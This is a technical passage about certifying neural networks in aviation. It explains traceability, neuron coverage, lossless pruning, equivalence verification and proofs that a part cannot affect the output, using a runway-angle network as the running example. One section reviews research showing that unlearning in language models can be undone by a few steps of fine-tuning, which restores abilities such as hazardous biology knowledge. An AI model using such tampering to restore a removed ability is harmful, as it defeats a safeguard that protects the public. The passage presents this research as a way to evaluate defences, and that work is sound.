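Dmitriev and colleagues propose a way around the traceability problem for level D products. Developers train the network as part of the system design, then give it to the programmers as a set of low-level requirements. The code then traces fully to the network. The network still doesn't trace to the high-level requirements, but DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so the developers can still comply. At levels A to C those objectives apply, so the traceability problem remains.

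This solves a compliance problem, but it would undermine an innocuity argument if the team also treated the trained network as its defined intended behavior. That definition would require every weight, so the list of unneeded parts would be empty. Intent would also fail, because the network's response to a dog would count as intended even though nobody wanted it. To keep the list meaningful, the team has to compare the network with a record that people wrote before training.

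Developers might instead classify the weights as a parameter data file, the DO-178C category for configuration tables and databases that influence a program without changing its code. The standard would then require them to verify all behaviour that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for a large network.

The FAA seems to have a different kind of traceability in mind, one that applies to decisions rather than weights. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance anticipates that applicants will have to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that humans can understand or oversee them. A team can name the requirement behind the decision to report an angle even if it cannot name one for any weight. But tracing decisions would not help the team find the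 unneeded parts, because a network can make a required decision partly for reasons that are not in the requirements.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried to replace code coverage with measures of what happens inside the network. Pei, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of units that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold:

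neuron coverage = (units whose output exceeds the threshold in at least one test) ÷ (all units)

Suppose a layer has five units, and over a set of runway pictures their highest outputs are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0, neuron coverage is 80%. With a threshold of 0.5 it is 60%, although neither the network nor the tests have changed.

The fourth unit is a reasonable candidate for the list because no picture activated it. However, it might respond to snow, and the testers might have forgotten to include snowy runways. When a test misses a line of code, engineers usually read the line to find out whether it is needed, but reading the fourth unit's weights is unlikely to be as helpful. The other four units are no easier to classify, because tests that follow the requirements will still activate units that serve no requirement. For example, a unit that once helped to recognise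 dogs may respond weakly to grass.

High neuron coverage is also a doubtful sign of good tests. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang, Gulzar and colleagues (2020) generated test sets designed to increase coverage. The sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, were more biased towards particular predictions and contained inputs that were less natural. This is evidence against maximising coverage, but it does not rule out using coverage to find units worth a closer look. A unit that stays at zero throughout the tests could still be nonzero for other inputs in the operating range.

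### Linking units to features

Cheng and colleagues suggested a substitute for traceability, in which engineers link individual units to features, the input conditions that activate them. A team could then mark the units for runway edges as needed and the units for fur as unneeded. When Cheng and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts a car's motion on a motorway, techniques such as deconvolution made the network only partly understandable. Deconvolution traces a unit's activity back to the part of the input that caused it.

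A unit may respond to several unrelated features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in an image-classification network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues, 2022) showed that small artificial networks can represent more features than they have units by sharing units among features that seldom occur together. Interference between the features then causes few errors in training.

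For the runway network, sharing could mean that a unit calculates

z = edge + fur − 0.5

where "edge" measures how clearly the grass edge of the runway is visible and "fur" measures how much of the picture looks like fur. Suppose the next layer adds 0.4 degrees to the angle for each 1 that the unit outputs. In an ordinary picture, edge is 1 and fur is 0, so the unit outputs 0.5 and adds 0.2 degrees. If a dog appears and fur rises to 1, the unit outputs 1.5 and adds 0.6 degrees. The dog has moved the angle by 0.4 degrees. An autopilot that tolerates half a degree could cope with one such unit, but two would exceed the tolerance.

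The team cannot classify this unit as needed or unneeded. Deleting it would remove its unneeded response to the dog, but also information about the runway edge that the angle depends on. No separate part of the unit produces the response to the dog.

Some researchers look for features in combinations of units. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe a layer's activity using a few entries at a time from a large dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the entries depend on the random numbers at the start of training. In one case, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features for part of a language model, only 30% of the features were the same in different runs. The result may not carry over exactly to image networks, but it is a reason to doubt that any single dictionary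 is a complete inventory of what a network responds to.

Cofer's list of tools includes another way of grouping units, in which engineers extract patterns of units being on or off that guarantee some desirable property of the output. These patterns could help to show that part of the network's behaviour is safe, but they do not separate the units that the requirements call for from the rest.

### Learned behaviours

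At this level, an entry describes a condition in the input and its effect on the output, such as "the angle increases by 0.4 degrees when a dog is on the runway". Such entries are more useful to safety engineers than a list of units, because the engineers can compare the effect directly with the safety assessment. But they are harder to find, since a behaviour has no location in the network that an engineer can look up.

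The training data are an unreliable guide to a network's unneeded behaviour. Cheng and colleagues checked that the data for their motorway network contained no examples of moving left when another vehicle was already there. They then trained networks of several sizes on the same data and calculated the highest leftward speed that each could suggest in that situation. For the five networks where they found the maximum, it ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second, and some of the networks did not meet the safety requirement. Leaving the dangerous manoeuvre out of the data had not prevented it, and a list of unneeded behaviour for one network would have been wrong for another.

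A team can begin with its description of the operating conditions, which EASA calls the operational design domain when it applies to the machine-learning part of a system. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that it must give the range and distribution of each operating parameter, in finer detail than the description for the whole system. For each parameter, the team can write down whether the requirements call for the distance or angle to depend on it. Both should depend on the aircraft's position but not on the height of the sun or how wet the tarmac is. If the network's outputs change with sun height or wetness, the team adds that dependence to the list of unneeded parts.

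This method finds only responses to conditions that somebody included in the description. In the example, the team can also search the 1,000 original classes for things that might appear near a runway, such as dogs and trucks, and then check its own runway pictures for accidental clues, such as tyre marks that happen to follow the centreline. These searches may find many unneeded responses, but a network can also respond to a texture or combination of shadows that is not on any of the lists.

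Cofer suggests that engineers could measure how complete a set of training pictures is by scenario instead of by pixel. They would describe scenes in a scripting language and generate labelled pictures from them, systematically varying the dog, the weather and the time of day. The resulting list could be only as complete as the scripting language's vocabulary.

A network that takes pictures as input has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. A colour picture of 224 by 224 points consists of 150,528 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. A small network can be much easier to test. Three sensor readings with 200 possible values each give 8 million combinations, and a team could plausibly test all of them. If the sensors produce values in between, the system can round them to tested values, an approach Cofer suggests for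 some simple systems. He thinks networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs might be approved up to level A if developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He excludes images from this category.

If "part" includes learned behaviours, nobody can show that the developers of the runway network have identified every unneeded part, which is Wasson and Holloway's first premise. The team can still use the list to find problems, but it cannot treat a behaviour's absence from the list as evidence that the network lacks that behaviour.

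### What aviation guidance asks for

Current guidance addresses unintended behaviour mainly through the network's data, operating conditions and tests. EASA's main guidance is its AI Concept Paper (second issue, March 2024). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that applicants must quantify how well the network will perform on new inputs and show that it is robust to small changes and abnormal situations. Werner and colleagues add that the operational design domain helps define how the machine-learning part should behave when it receives data unlike its training data. None of the objectives they describe requires a list of unneeded units or functions. The question does not yet arise in Europe at levels A and B, because EASA will at first accept machine learning only in less critical items.

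EASA is still developing its rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) gives 3 June 2026 as the publication date of a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper. In the same paper, it acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe a data-driven system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements. It suggests that authorities ask what the system should not be used for, and how the applicant will detect and manage unexpected behaviour in service. The first question would be a useful prompt for the inventory, since a team that reuses a 1,000-class network ought to be able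 to name 1,000 things it does not need the network to recognise.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, describes a draft that covers only supervised networks that stop learning before deployment, and only up to level C. The draft is meant to limit development errors and unintended behaviours at the system level. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but that date has slipped, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

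A team that wants to reuse evidence from these processes in an innocuity argument should check what "unintended behaviour" means in each. In his 2023 outline of the SAE and EUROCAE process, Cofer divides the work of showing its absence into three topics:

- generalisation, or how the network responds to new inputs between its training examples;
- stability, or whether small changes in the input cause large changes in the output;
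- robustness, or how it responds near the edge of the operational design domain.

The FAA uses the term more narrowly. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA calls a model's output intended when the input is inside the operational design domain and unintended when it is outside.

If the domain includes runways with animals on them, the 0.4-degree response to the dog counts as intended behaviour under the FAA's definition. Testers might record it as an error if their pictures included dogs, but they would not look for it as unintended behaviour. Under Cofer's scheme it could count as a failure of generalisation. For an innocuity argument it is surplus in both cases, because the angle is not required to depend on dogs.

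## Removing unneeded parts and checking that nothing else changed

An applicant who removes an unneeded part does not have to argue that it is harmless. Removal is therefore the strongest answer to an official who asks what the unneeded parts can do, but the applicant must then show that the remaining parts still work as before. This is easy if the removed part is a library routine that the network never called. It is much harder if the applicant removed thousands of small weights that each contributed a little to the output. With a large pretrained model, the developers may not even be able to tell whether they removed anything.

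### Generating only the code that the network uses

The team can generate a program directly from the trained runway network instead of deleting the 142 library operators that the network does not use. ACETONE, a code generator for aeronautical systems, does this by reading a description of the network and writing C code for each layer in turn.

Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, argue that the generated code can be trusted because it carries out the operations in the network's description and its outputs match those of the training software to within numerical error. Engineers can also estimate the longest time the code could take to run, which helps them assess whether any surplus parts could delay the output. The tool accepts only trained feed-forward networks, and the memory on the aircraft's computer limits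 their size.

Generating code can also add parts. The extended version of ACETONE divides the layers between several processor cores to finish sooner, and sometimes calculates the same layer on two cores to avoid the delay of passing the result between them. The cores need synchronisation code to wait for one another. No requirement about the runway angle covers this code, so the team would have to write derived requirements for it. The cores also slow each other down when they use the shared memory at the same time. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues leave this effect out of their study and add a margin to every running time instead. An applicant would need to justify the size of that margin.

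The file that describes the network can also be ambiguous. Many tools use the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the ONNX documentation defines the convolution operator, which most image networks depend on, in a single sentence with no mathematics. For details of some other operators, it refers readers to software packages such as PyTorch. Two code generators could therefore read the same file and produce programs that behave differently.

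A working group is writing SONNX, a stricter version of the ONNX format for safety-related systems. The group describes each operator in words, mathematics and examples, restricts its options, and derives a formal specification from the description. In *SONNX*, Jenn presents the group's first results and explains where ordinary ONNX falls short for certification. Restricting the options also helps with innocuity, because forbidden options need no code.

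### Cutting an unused head

The runway network's distance and angle outputs do not depend on the scores from its 1,000-class head. The team can confirm this by following the connections on the network's diagram, then delete the head and its 2,049,000 parameters. It can then run the same pictures through both versions. If the remaining layers use the same compiled code on the same processor, the distance and angle should agree to the last digit. If they do not, either the diagram is wrong or a tool has rearranged the calculation, and the team needs to find out which.

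The team may then claim that the product cannot output a dog breed, but not that the shared layers have stopped responding to dogs.

Removing a head can make other parts unnecessary. Suppose the distance and angle calculations both give zero weight to one of the 2,048 numbers that the shared layers produce. Once the 1,000-class head is gone, nothing uses that number, so the team can delete it and any units used only to compute it. But training rarely makes a weight exactly zero unless the developers encourage it to.

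### Deleting units without changing the output

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, developed a method that makes a network smaller but keeps its output exactly the same for every input in a stated range. Their algorithm, LEO, works through the network layer by layer:

1. It deletes inactive units. A solver identifies them by showing that the sum z can never be positive for any input in the range.
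2. It deletes units whose incoming weights are all zero. Such a unit always outputs the same number, so LEO adds its contribution to the biases of the next layer.
3. It finds units for which z is always positive, so that the ReLU never changes anything. If the weights of one such unit are a combination of the weights of others, LEO deletes it and adjusts the next layer to make up for it.
4. If z is always positive for every unit left in a layer, LEO deletes the whole layer and connects its neighbours directly.

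For example, take a layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1, and three units:

A = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)
B = ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ + 3)
C = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

The next layer calculates 3A + 0.5B + 4C − 2. The sum inside C is never above −0.5, so C always outputs zero and LEO deletes it. The sums inside A and B are always positive, and B's weights are twice A's, so B = 2(A − 1) + 3 = 2A + 1. Substituting this for B reduces the calculation to 4A − 1.5. Only A is left, and because A never outputs zero, LEO can delete A's layer too and calculate 4x₁ + 8x₂ + 2.5. For the inputs 1 and 0, the original network and all the shorter versions output 6.5.

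The bias is easy to get wrong. Serra and colleagues subtract A's bias in their proof to compute the correction for B, but they add it in the printed algorithm. A programmer who copied the printed algorithm would get 4A + 0.5 and an output of 8.5. The team should therefore check the compressed network itself instead of relying on the proof that the method is sound.

The result also depends on the input range. If a faulty sensor sends −2 and 0, the network outputs 4 with the original three units, but the shortest version outputs −5.5. The team needs to either put a range check in front of the network or restrict its claim to inputs between 0 and 1.

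#### How much the method removes

Serra and colleagues tested LEO on networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The networks had two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output. Some of them had trained with ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes many of them towards zero. For layers of 100 units, the averages over 31 networks per row were:

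| Penalty during training | Accuracy | Units removed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.7 |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 61.6 |

Across all the network sizes tested, LEO removed between 8% and 31% of the hidden units from networks trained with the penalty, and none from networks trained without it. All the removed units were inactive. Many other units were always positive, but LEO merged none of them. A modest penalty also improved accuracy slightly. A team that trains its own network can therefore plan for removal with little loss of accuracy, but a team that buys a finished network may find nothing to remove.

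LEO took six to eight minutes for each of the larger networks. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, sped up the search by examining all the units together. Their solver looks for an input that switches on units not yet seen on, or switches off units not yet seen off. It removes those units from the list and repeats the search until no such input exists. The remaining units are always on or always off. This method was typically 83 times faster than the earlier one on MNIST, and 183 times faster on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

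The 2021 method removed about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections from MNIST networks trained with the right penalty, which were as accurate as networks trained without a penalty. On CIFAR-10 it removed up to 56% of the connections. The networks had up to five layers of 100 units or two layers of 800. The wider design has about 1.3 million weights on MNIST, compared with 23 million in the shared layers of the runway network. Serra and colleagues say their approach does not extend to very large networks.

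They also tried skipping the solver and assuming that a unit was always on or always off if it had stayed that way for every training image. On the test images, between 0.6% and 1.2% of those units behaved differently. The error is small, but a team that used this shortcut could no longer claim that the network's function was unchanged. The affected units are also the ones that respond to something the training images lacked, which for an aircraft might be a snow-covered runway.

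### Pruning by weight size

Developers usually prune a network to save memory or time. The most common method, magnitude pruning, sets the smallest weights to zero and often retrains the rest to recover lost accuracy. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) defines the general aim as the highest accuracy on a dataset within a given budget. This aim does not limit how much the output may change for any particular input.

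A weight's size is also a poor guide to whether the network needs it. Serra and colleagues compared magnitude pruning with their exact method and found that some connections to inactive units had such large weights that magnitude pruning would have kept them until it had removed about 99% of the network. When both methods removed the same number of connections, magnitude pruning kept 18% of those that the exact method had shown to be useless, so it must have removed an equal number that had not been shown to be useless.

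Pruning can make a network worse on rare inputs without changing its average accuracy. Suppose a team tests the runway network on 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show snow, and counts an angle as wrong if it is off by more than half a degree. Before pruning, the network gets 200 pictures wrong, including five with snow. After pruning, it still gets 200 wrong, but 30 of them show snow. Accuracy is 98% both times, although the error rate on snow has risen from 5% to 30%.

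Something similar happens in practice. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained groups of image classifiers at different levels of pruning and looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. Comparing groups made it less likely that a difference came from the random start of training. Overall accuracy was similar, but the pruned and unpruned networks disagreed on a small set of images, many of them atypical, noisy or from poorly represented parts of the data. Serra and colleagues, citing the same work, add that pruning most harmed performance on images that were already difficult for the original network to classify, and made networks less robust to noise.

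After magnitude pruning, an applicant can claim that the deleted weights are absent, but not that the network has less unneeded behaviour. Retraining may have introduced new unneeded behaviour. Evidence about the original network applies to the pruned one only if the applicant can bound how much the two differ.

### Comparing the old network with the new one

Comparing the weights of the two networks is not enough, because many sets of weights describe the same function. Developers can even reorder the units of a layer without altering what the network calculates, as *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) explains. The comparison has to cover outputs, and the team has to choose what counts as equal:

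| Type of equivalence | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exact | The same output for every input in the range |
| Within a tolerance | Outputs that differ by no more than a set amount, for every input in the range |
| Same class | The same top-scoring class for every input in the range |
| Same class when confident | The same top-scoring class wherever the original network's confidence is above a threshold |
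| Probabilistic | Outputs within the tolerance for at least a stated share of the input range |

The runway network outputs numbers, so a tolerance suits it best. If the autopilot can tolerate an error of half a degree, the team might allow a tenth of a degree for the change and keep the rest for other sources of error. A network that classifies taxiway signs should instead output the same class as before the change. Suppose that, for one image, it scores the correct sign at 0.501 and another sign at 0.499. If the first score falls by 0.002 and the second rises by 0.002, both stay within a tolerance of 0.01, but the network now picks the wrong sign.

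#### How the tools work

A tool can limit how much two networks' outputs differ more tightly by tracking the difference directly than by calculating each network's output range separately and comparing the ranges. Suppose the original network multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by 2, and the new version multiplies it by 2.01. Their outputs range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 2.01, so the ranges alone allow a difference of up to 2.01. A tool that tracks the difference finds that it is 0.01 times the input, which is never more than 0.01.

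Differential verification does this layer by layer. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeryDiff, a tool that tracks the possible outputs of both networks and the possible difference between them. If the bound on the difference is too loose, VeryDiff splits the input range in half and tries again on each half. In the worst case this takes a very long time. Proving equivalence within a tolerance is coNP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Teuber and colleagues proved that same-class equivalence is also coNP-complete.

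VeryDiff compared the ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots how to avoid a collision, with pruned versions of them. The original networks each have five inputs and 300 hidden units. VeryDiff proved equivalence within a tolerance in 150 cases and found a counterexample in 153. The best of the other tools proved equivalence in 121. On MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 352 cases and the next best tool in 175, but each case covered only small changes to one picture. A result like the MNIST one would show that pruning the runway network made little difference to its output on pictures very close to the ones the team already had. It would not cover a runway in weather that none of those pictures show.

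Teuber and colleagues consider it typically impossible to prove that a pruned network always chooses the same class as the original over larger parts of the input range, since pruning invariably changes the network's behaviour. They therefore propose requiring the same class only where the original network is confident. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 cases of this kind and a leading general-purpose tool proved 18. This compromise is sensible for many uses, but it excludes the inputs on which the original network had low confidence, where pruning tends to do the most harm.

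Differential verification also depends on the two networks having similar weights, so it would probably help less if a team replaced its network with a smaller one trained separately to imitate it. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) describes a test of such a replacement, from five layers of 1,024 units to five layers of 128. An applicant who made such a replacement would also have to look for unneeded behaviour in the new network.

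#### Equivalence with a stated probability

Li and colleagues consider it too strict to reject a compressed network because of one rare input. Their tool, SimCert, calculates a lower limit on the share of inputs for which the original and compressed networks agree within a tolerance. It puts zeros where pruning deleted units so that the two networks still have matching structures. For the largest MNIST networks tested, which had four layers of 1,024 units, SimCert could guarantee agreement on an average of 99.99% of the inputs around a given picture, provided no pixel's brightness changed by more than about 1.7% of the full scale.

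Whether 99.99% is enough depends on how the product uses the network. If the runway network reports an angle 20 times a second, disagreeing on one picture in 10,000 means disagreeing about once every eight minutes. This assumes that the pictures are a random sample from the range SimCert used, but SimCert treats each input number as independent of the others, and neighbouring points in a real picture tend to change together. The remaining 0.01% could include every picture with a particular pattern of shadows, in which case the networks might disagree throughout a landing. An applicant could use the 99.99% figure to support an argument about failure rates, but would need separate evidence about the inputs the aircraft will meet.

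### Quantisation, new hardware and changes after approval

Preparing a network for the aircraft can change its output even if the team deletes nothing. Quantisation replaces the original weights with less precise numbers, often small integers, to save memory and time. This changes almost every weight slightly, so the team has to compare the two versions as it would after pruning. It may be able to reuse part of an earlier proof about the original network. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a way to do this when checking a compressed network, and more of the proof can be reused after quantisation than after pruning.

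A new compiler or processor can alter the output without changing any weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001. If it does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. A compiler that reorders additions to save time, or a program that spreads them over several cores, can therefore change the angle slightly.

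Cordeiro and colleagues warn that a proof may not hold for the deployed network, because verification tools may use exact arithmetic while the deployed network uses rounded numbers. A unit whose sum never exceeds −0.5 will stay inactive after any plausible rounding, but one whose sum can reach −0.0000001 might not, so the team should decide how far below zero the sum must stay before it calls a unit inactive. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* proposes another safeguard, a description language in which engineers can trace how they divided a trained network between parallel processors.

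After approval, the applicant should work out which evidence each change affects:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Different compiler or processor | Output differences from rounding, running time, and margins for inactive units |
| More processor cores | The same, plus synchronisation and competition for memory |
| Quantisation or pruning | Equivalence within the tolerance, and results on rare conditions |
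| Retraining | Almost everything, including the list of unneeded behaviours |
| Wider operating conditions | Every claim about inactive units, including the ones already deleted |

The last row is easy to overlook because the network stays the same. Suppose the team deleted units that were inactive for all daytime pictures, and the operator now wants to fly at night. Some of those units might have responded to runway lights, so the team would have to repeat the analysis on the original network for the wider range of pictures. Ariane 5 failed after a similar oversight, when its developers reused existing software for a different trajectory.

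Small changes can also add up. If each of five updates shifts the angle by up to a tenth of a degree from the previous version, the fifth could differ by half a degree from the network the authority approved. The team should compare each update with the approved version, and keep that version together with its input range, tolerances and test pictures. It also needs to confirm that every aircraft carries the file the team checked, a step Knight Capital failed to take with its eight servers.

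### Removing an ability from a pretrained model

Suppose an airline wants a large language model to answer mechanics' questions about maintenance manuals. The supplier trained the model on an enormous collection of text, so it may also be able to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The airline doesn't require this ability, and nobody knows of a head or group of units that contains it. The supplier can try to remove it with further training, which is called unlearning, or leave the relevant text out of the training data.

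#### Unlearning

In unlearning, developers train the finished model further so that it answers badly on the unwanted subject and normally on everything else. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether this also removes the knowledge from the model's weights. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that the models were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other facts that nobody could guess from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on these other facts, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

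Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, could undo leading unlearning methods with no more than 16 steps of further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested an idealised form of unlearning by training a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, but the unwanted ability still came back after a little more training. So an unlearned model may still have an ability even if it answers like a model that never had it.

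If nobody retrains the model on the aircraft, an ability that no input can bring out does no harm. But a language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Che and colleagues also found that success at restoring an ability by altering the model helped to predict success with inputs they had not yet tried. If a few steps of training bring the ability back, the applicant should suspect that some untested input might too. Unlearning therefore supports a claim that the ability is suppressed for the kinds of input that the team tested. The applicant would have to treat the ability like deactivated code and show what keeps it from becoming active.

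Lee and colleagues strengthened the result by training a new model, from random weights, on the outputs of the unlearned one. The new model learned the visible behaviour but not the hidden ability. This takes much more compute than unlearning alone, and it requires separate evidence for everything else the new model does.

#### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained several models from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights each. Filtering did not hurt the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods could withstand.

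This comes much closer to absence, because the filtered models had to learn the subject instead of recovering it. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the question or came from a search tool, so an applicant could claim that the knowledge is absent, though not that the ability to apply it is. The maintenance assistant would therefore need limits on what it can look up. Filters also miss some dangerous material, so the reliability of a claim about the data depends on the filter's error rate.

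Filtering works better for facts than for behaviour. A model is unlikely to produce a detailed laboratory procedure that was absent from its training data, but it can easily produce an unsafe response by generalising from harmless examples. Cheng and colleagues' motorway networks did this when they output a suggestion to move left into another vehicle. Training the runway network from scratch on runway pictures would avoid inheriting a detector for dog breeds, but it would not guarantee that the angle stays the same when a dog appears.

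A third method aims to confine the ability to weights that developers can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) labelled the unwanted material and trained their models so that this material changed only a reserved set of weights, which they then removed. On a model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, this worked better than filtering when some text was wrongly labelled. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took seven times as many steps as it did after a common unlearning method. An applicant could point to the deleted weights, as with an unused head, but would still have to test how much knowledge of biology remained in the other weights.

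## Proving that a part cannot change the output

A team that cannot remove an unneeded part may still be able to prove that the part does not affect the output. Unlike a test, a proof covers every input in a stated range. The proof is easy when no connection leads from the part to the output, and current tools can often handle harder cases if the network has only a few inputs. For networks that take images as input, the tools mostly prove claims about slight variations of one image at a time.

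### Three claims an applicant could make

Let f(x) be the network's output for the input x, D the input range, and S the unneeded part. Switching S off means replacing everything it outputs with zero, and f₀(x) is the network's output when S is off. The applicant could claim:

- No influence: for every x in D, f(x) = f₀(x).
- Bounded influence: for every x in D, f(x) and f₀(x) differ by at most e.
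- Harmlessness: for every x in D, f(x) stays within limits that the safety assessment accepts, whatever S outputs.

Harmlessness is closest to what Innocuity requires. Proving that a part has no influence is more than is needed, but it is enough to show that the part does no harm through the output. If the output is dangerous even though f(x) = f₀(x), the parts that the requirements call for are at fault, and Correctness covers that case.

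Bounded influence is enough only if the safety assessment still holds when the output changes by up to e. Suppose a steering command must never exceed 10 degrees. If the command never exceeds 9.5 degrees with S off, and S changes it by at most 0.4 degrees, the full network's command never exceeds 9.9 degrees.

Nobody needs to understand S to prove harmlessness, but the limits can be hard to write down. A limit of 30 degrees on the runway angle would allow an angle that is wrong by 20 degrees. A useful limit would have to bound the error, so the team would need a mathematical definition of the correct angle for every picture. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, considers this kind of proof unrealistic for tasks such as recognising cats, because nobody can define such tasks mathematically. The claims about influence avoid the problem because they compare the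 network with itself.

The team should make its claim about all the unneeded parts together. Suppose units a and b both output at least 1 for every input in D, and the network calculates 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The result is 1 with both units on or with either one switched off, but 0 with both off. The team could correctly prove that each unit has no influence when the other is on, but it could not delete both.

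### Following the connections

Albarghouthi treats a network as a graph in which each node performs an operation and arrows show where its result goes. To find the parts that cannot affect a required output, an engineer starts at that output and marks every node that feeds it, then every node that feeds a marked node, and so on. The unmarked nodes cannot affect the output for any input, so the engineer doesn't need to choose D. The search is fast because it examines each connection only once.

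In the runway network, the search marks the head for distance and angle and all the shared layers, but not the 1,000-class head.

The graph has to include the software around the network. For example, if the program uses the taxiway signs it reads to adjust the camera's exposure, a path runs from the sign-reading output through the camera to the next picture and the next angle. Albarghouthi handles networks that feed results back into themselves by drawing a copy of the graph for each step, and the team can do the same for successive pictures.

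A missing path does not rule out every kind of impact, because the graph describes the calculation and not the program that carries it out. The unneeded head still takes processor time, which could delay the angle. A programming error in the head could overwrite memory that holds the angle, and an arithmetic error could stop the whole program, as one did on Ariane 5. The team can address these risks with the usual methods for conventional software. The head also influenced the shared weights during training, and switching it off afterwards does not undo that.

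### A small network worked by hand

When a path does exist, the team has to examine the numbers. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2.5)
y = h₁ − h₂ + 4h₃

Suppose h₃ is the unneeded part. It connects to y with a weight of 4. But x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, so the sum inside h₃ is at most −0.5 and h₃ is always zero. This proves that switching h₃ off does not change y for any input in this range.

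If x₁ rises to 1.6 while x₂ is 1, the sum inside h₃ is 0.1, so h₃ adds 0.4 to y, making the output 2.4 instead of 2. If y is an angle in degrees and the autopilot tolerates an error of half a degree, this 0.4-degree error may be acceptable, provided that other errors total no more than a tenth of a degree. It is not acceptable if the safety assessment allows only a tenth of a degree of error from unneeded parts.

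The largest possible influence depends heavily on D:

| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Most that h₃ can add to y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 0 to 1.25 | 0 to 1.25 | 0 |
| 0 to 1.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 6 |

A proof of harmlessness would have to allow h₃ to take any value, so y would have no upper limit. If the designers capped h₃ at 0.05, it could add at most 0.2 to y. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the rest of the network never outputs more than 2, so y would stay at or below 2.2 whatever weights h₃ had. If 2.2 is acceptable under the safety assessment, the team has proved harmlessness for inputs in that range without analysing h₃.

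### Quick bounds, and why they can fail

In a network with thousands of units, proving that a part cannot change the output requires a program called a verifier. A verifier is sound if every claim it reports as true is true, and complete if it can prove every true claim. Soundness matters more for an innocuity argument, because an unsound verifier can lead the team to approve a dangerous part, whereas an incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown", which delays the team.

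The simplest sound method is to calculate an interval for each unit from the intervals of the units that feed it. In the example, x₁ + x₂ − 2.5 lies between −2.5 and −0.5, so h₃ is always 0, which proves the claim about h₃.

Interval bounds cannot prove every true claim. Suppose two units are identical, a = b = ReLU(x₁), with x₁ between 0 and 1, and a third unit calculates ReLU(a − b − 0.5). Since a − b − 0.5 is always −0.5, the third unit always outputs 0. But the interval method only records that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so it allows for impossible combinations such as a = 1 and b = 0. It therefore gives a − b − 0.5 an interval from −1.5 to 0.5 and cannot rule out that the third unit switches on.

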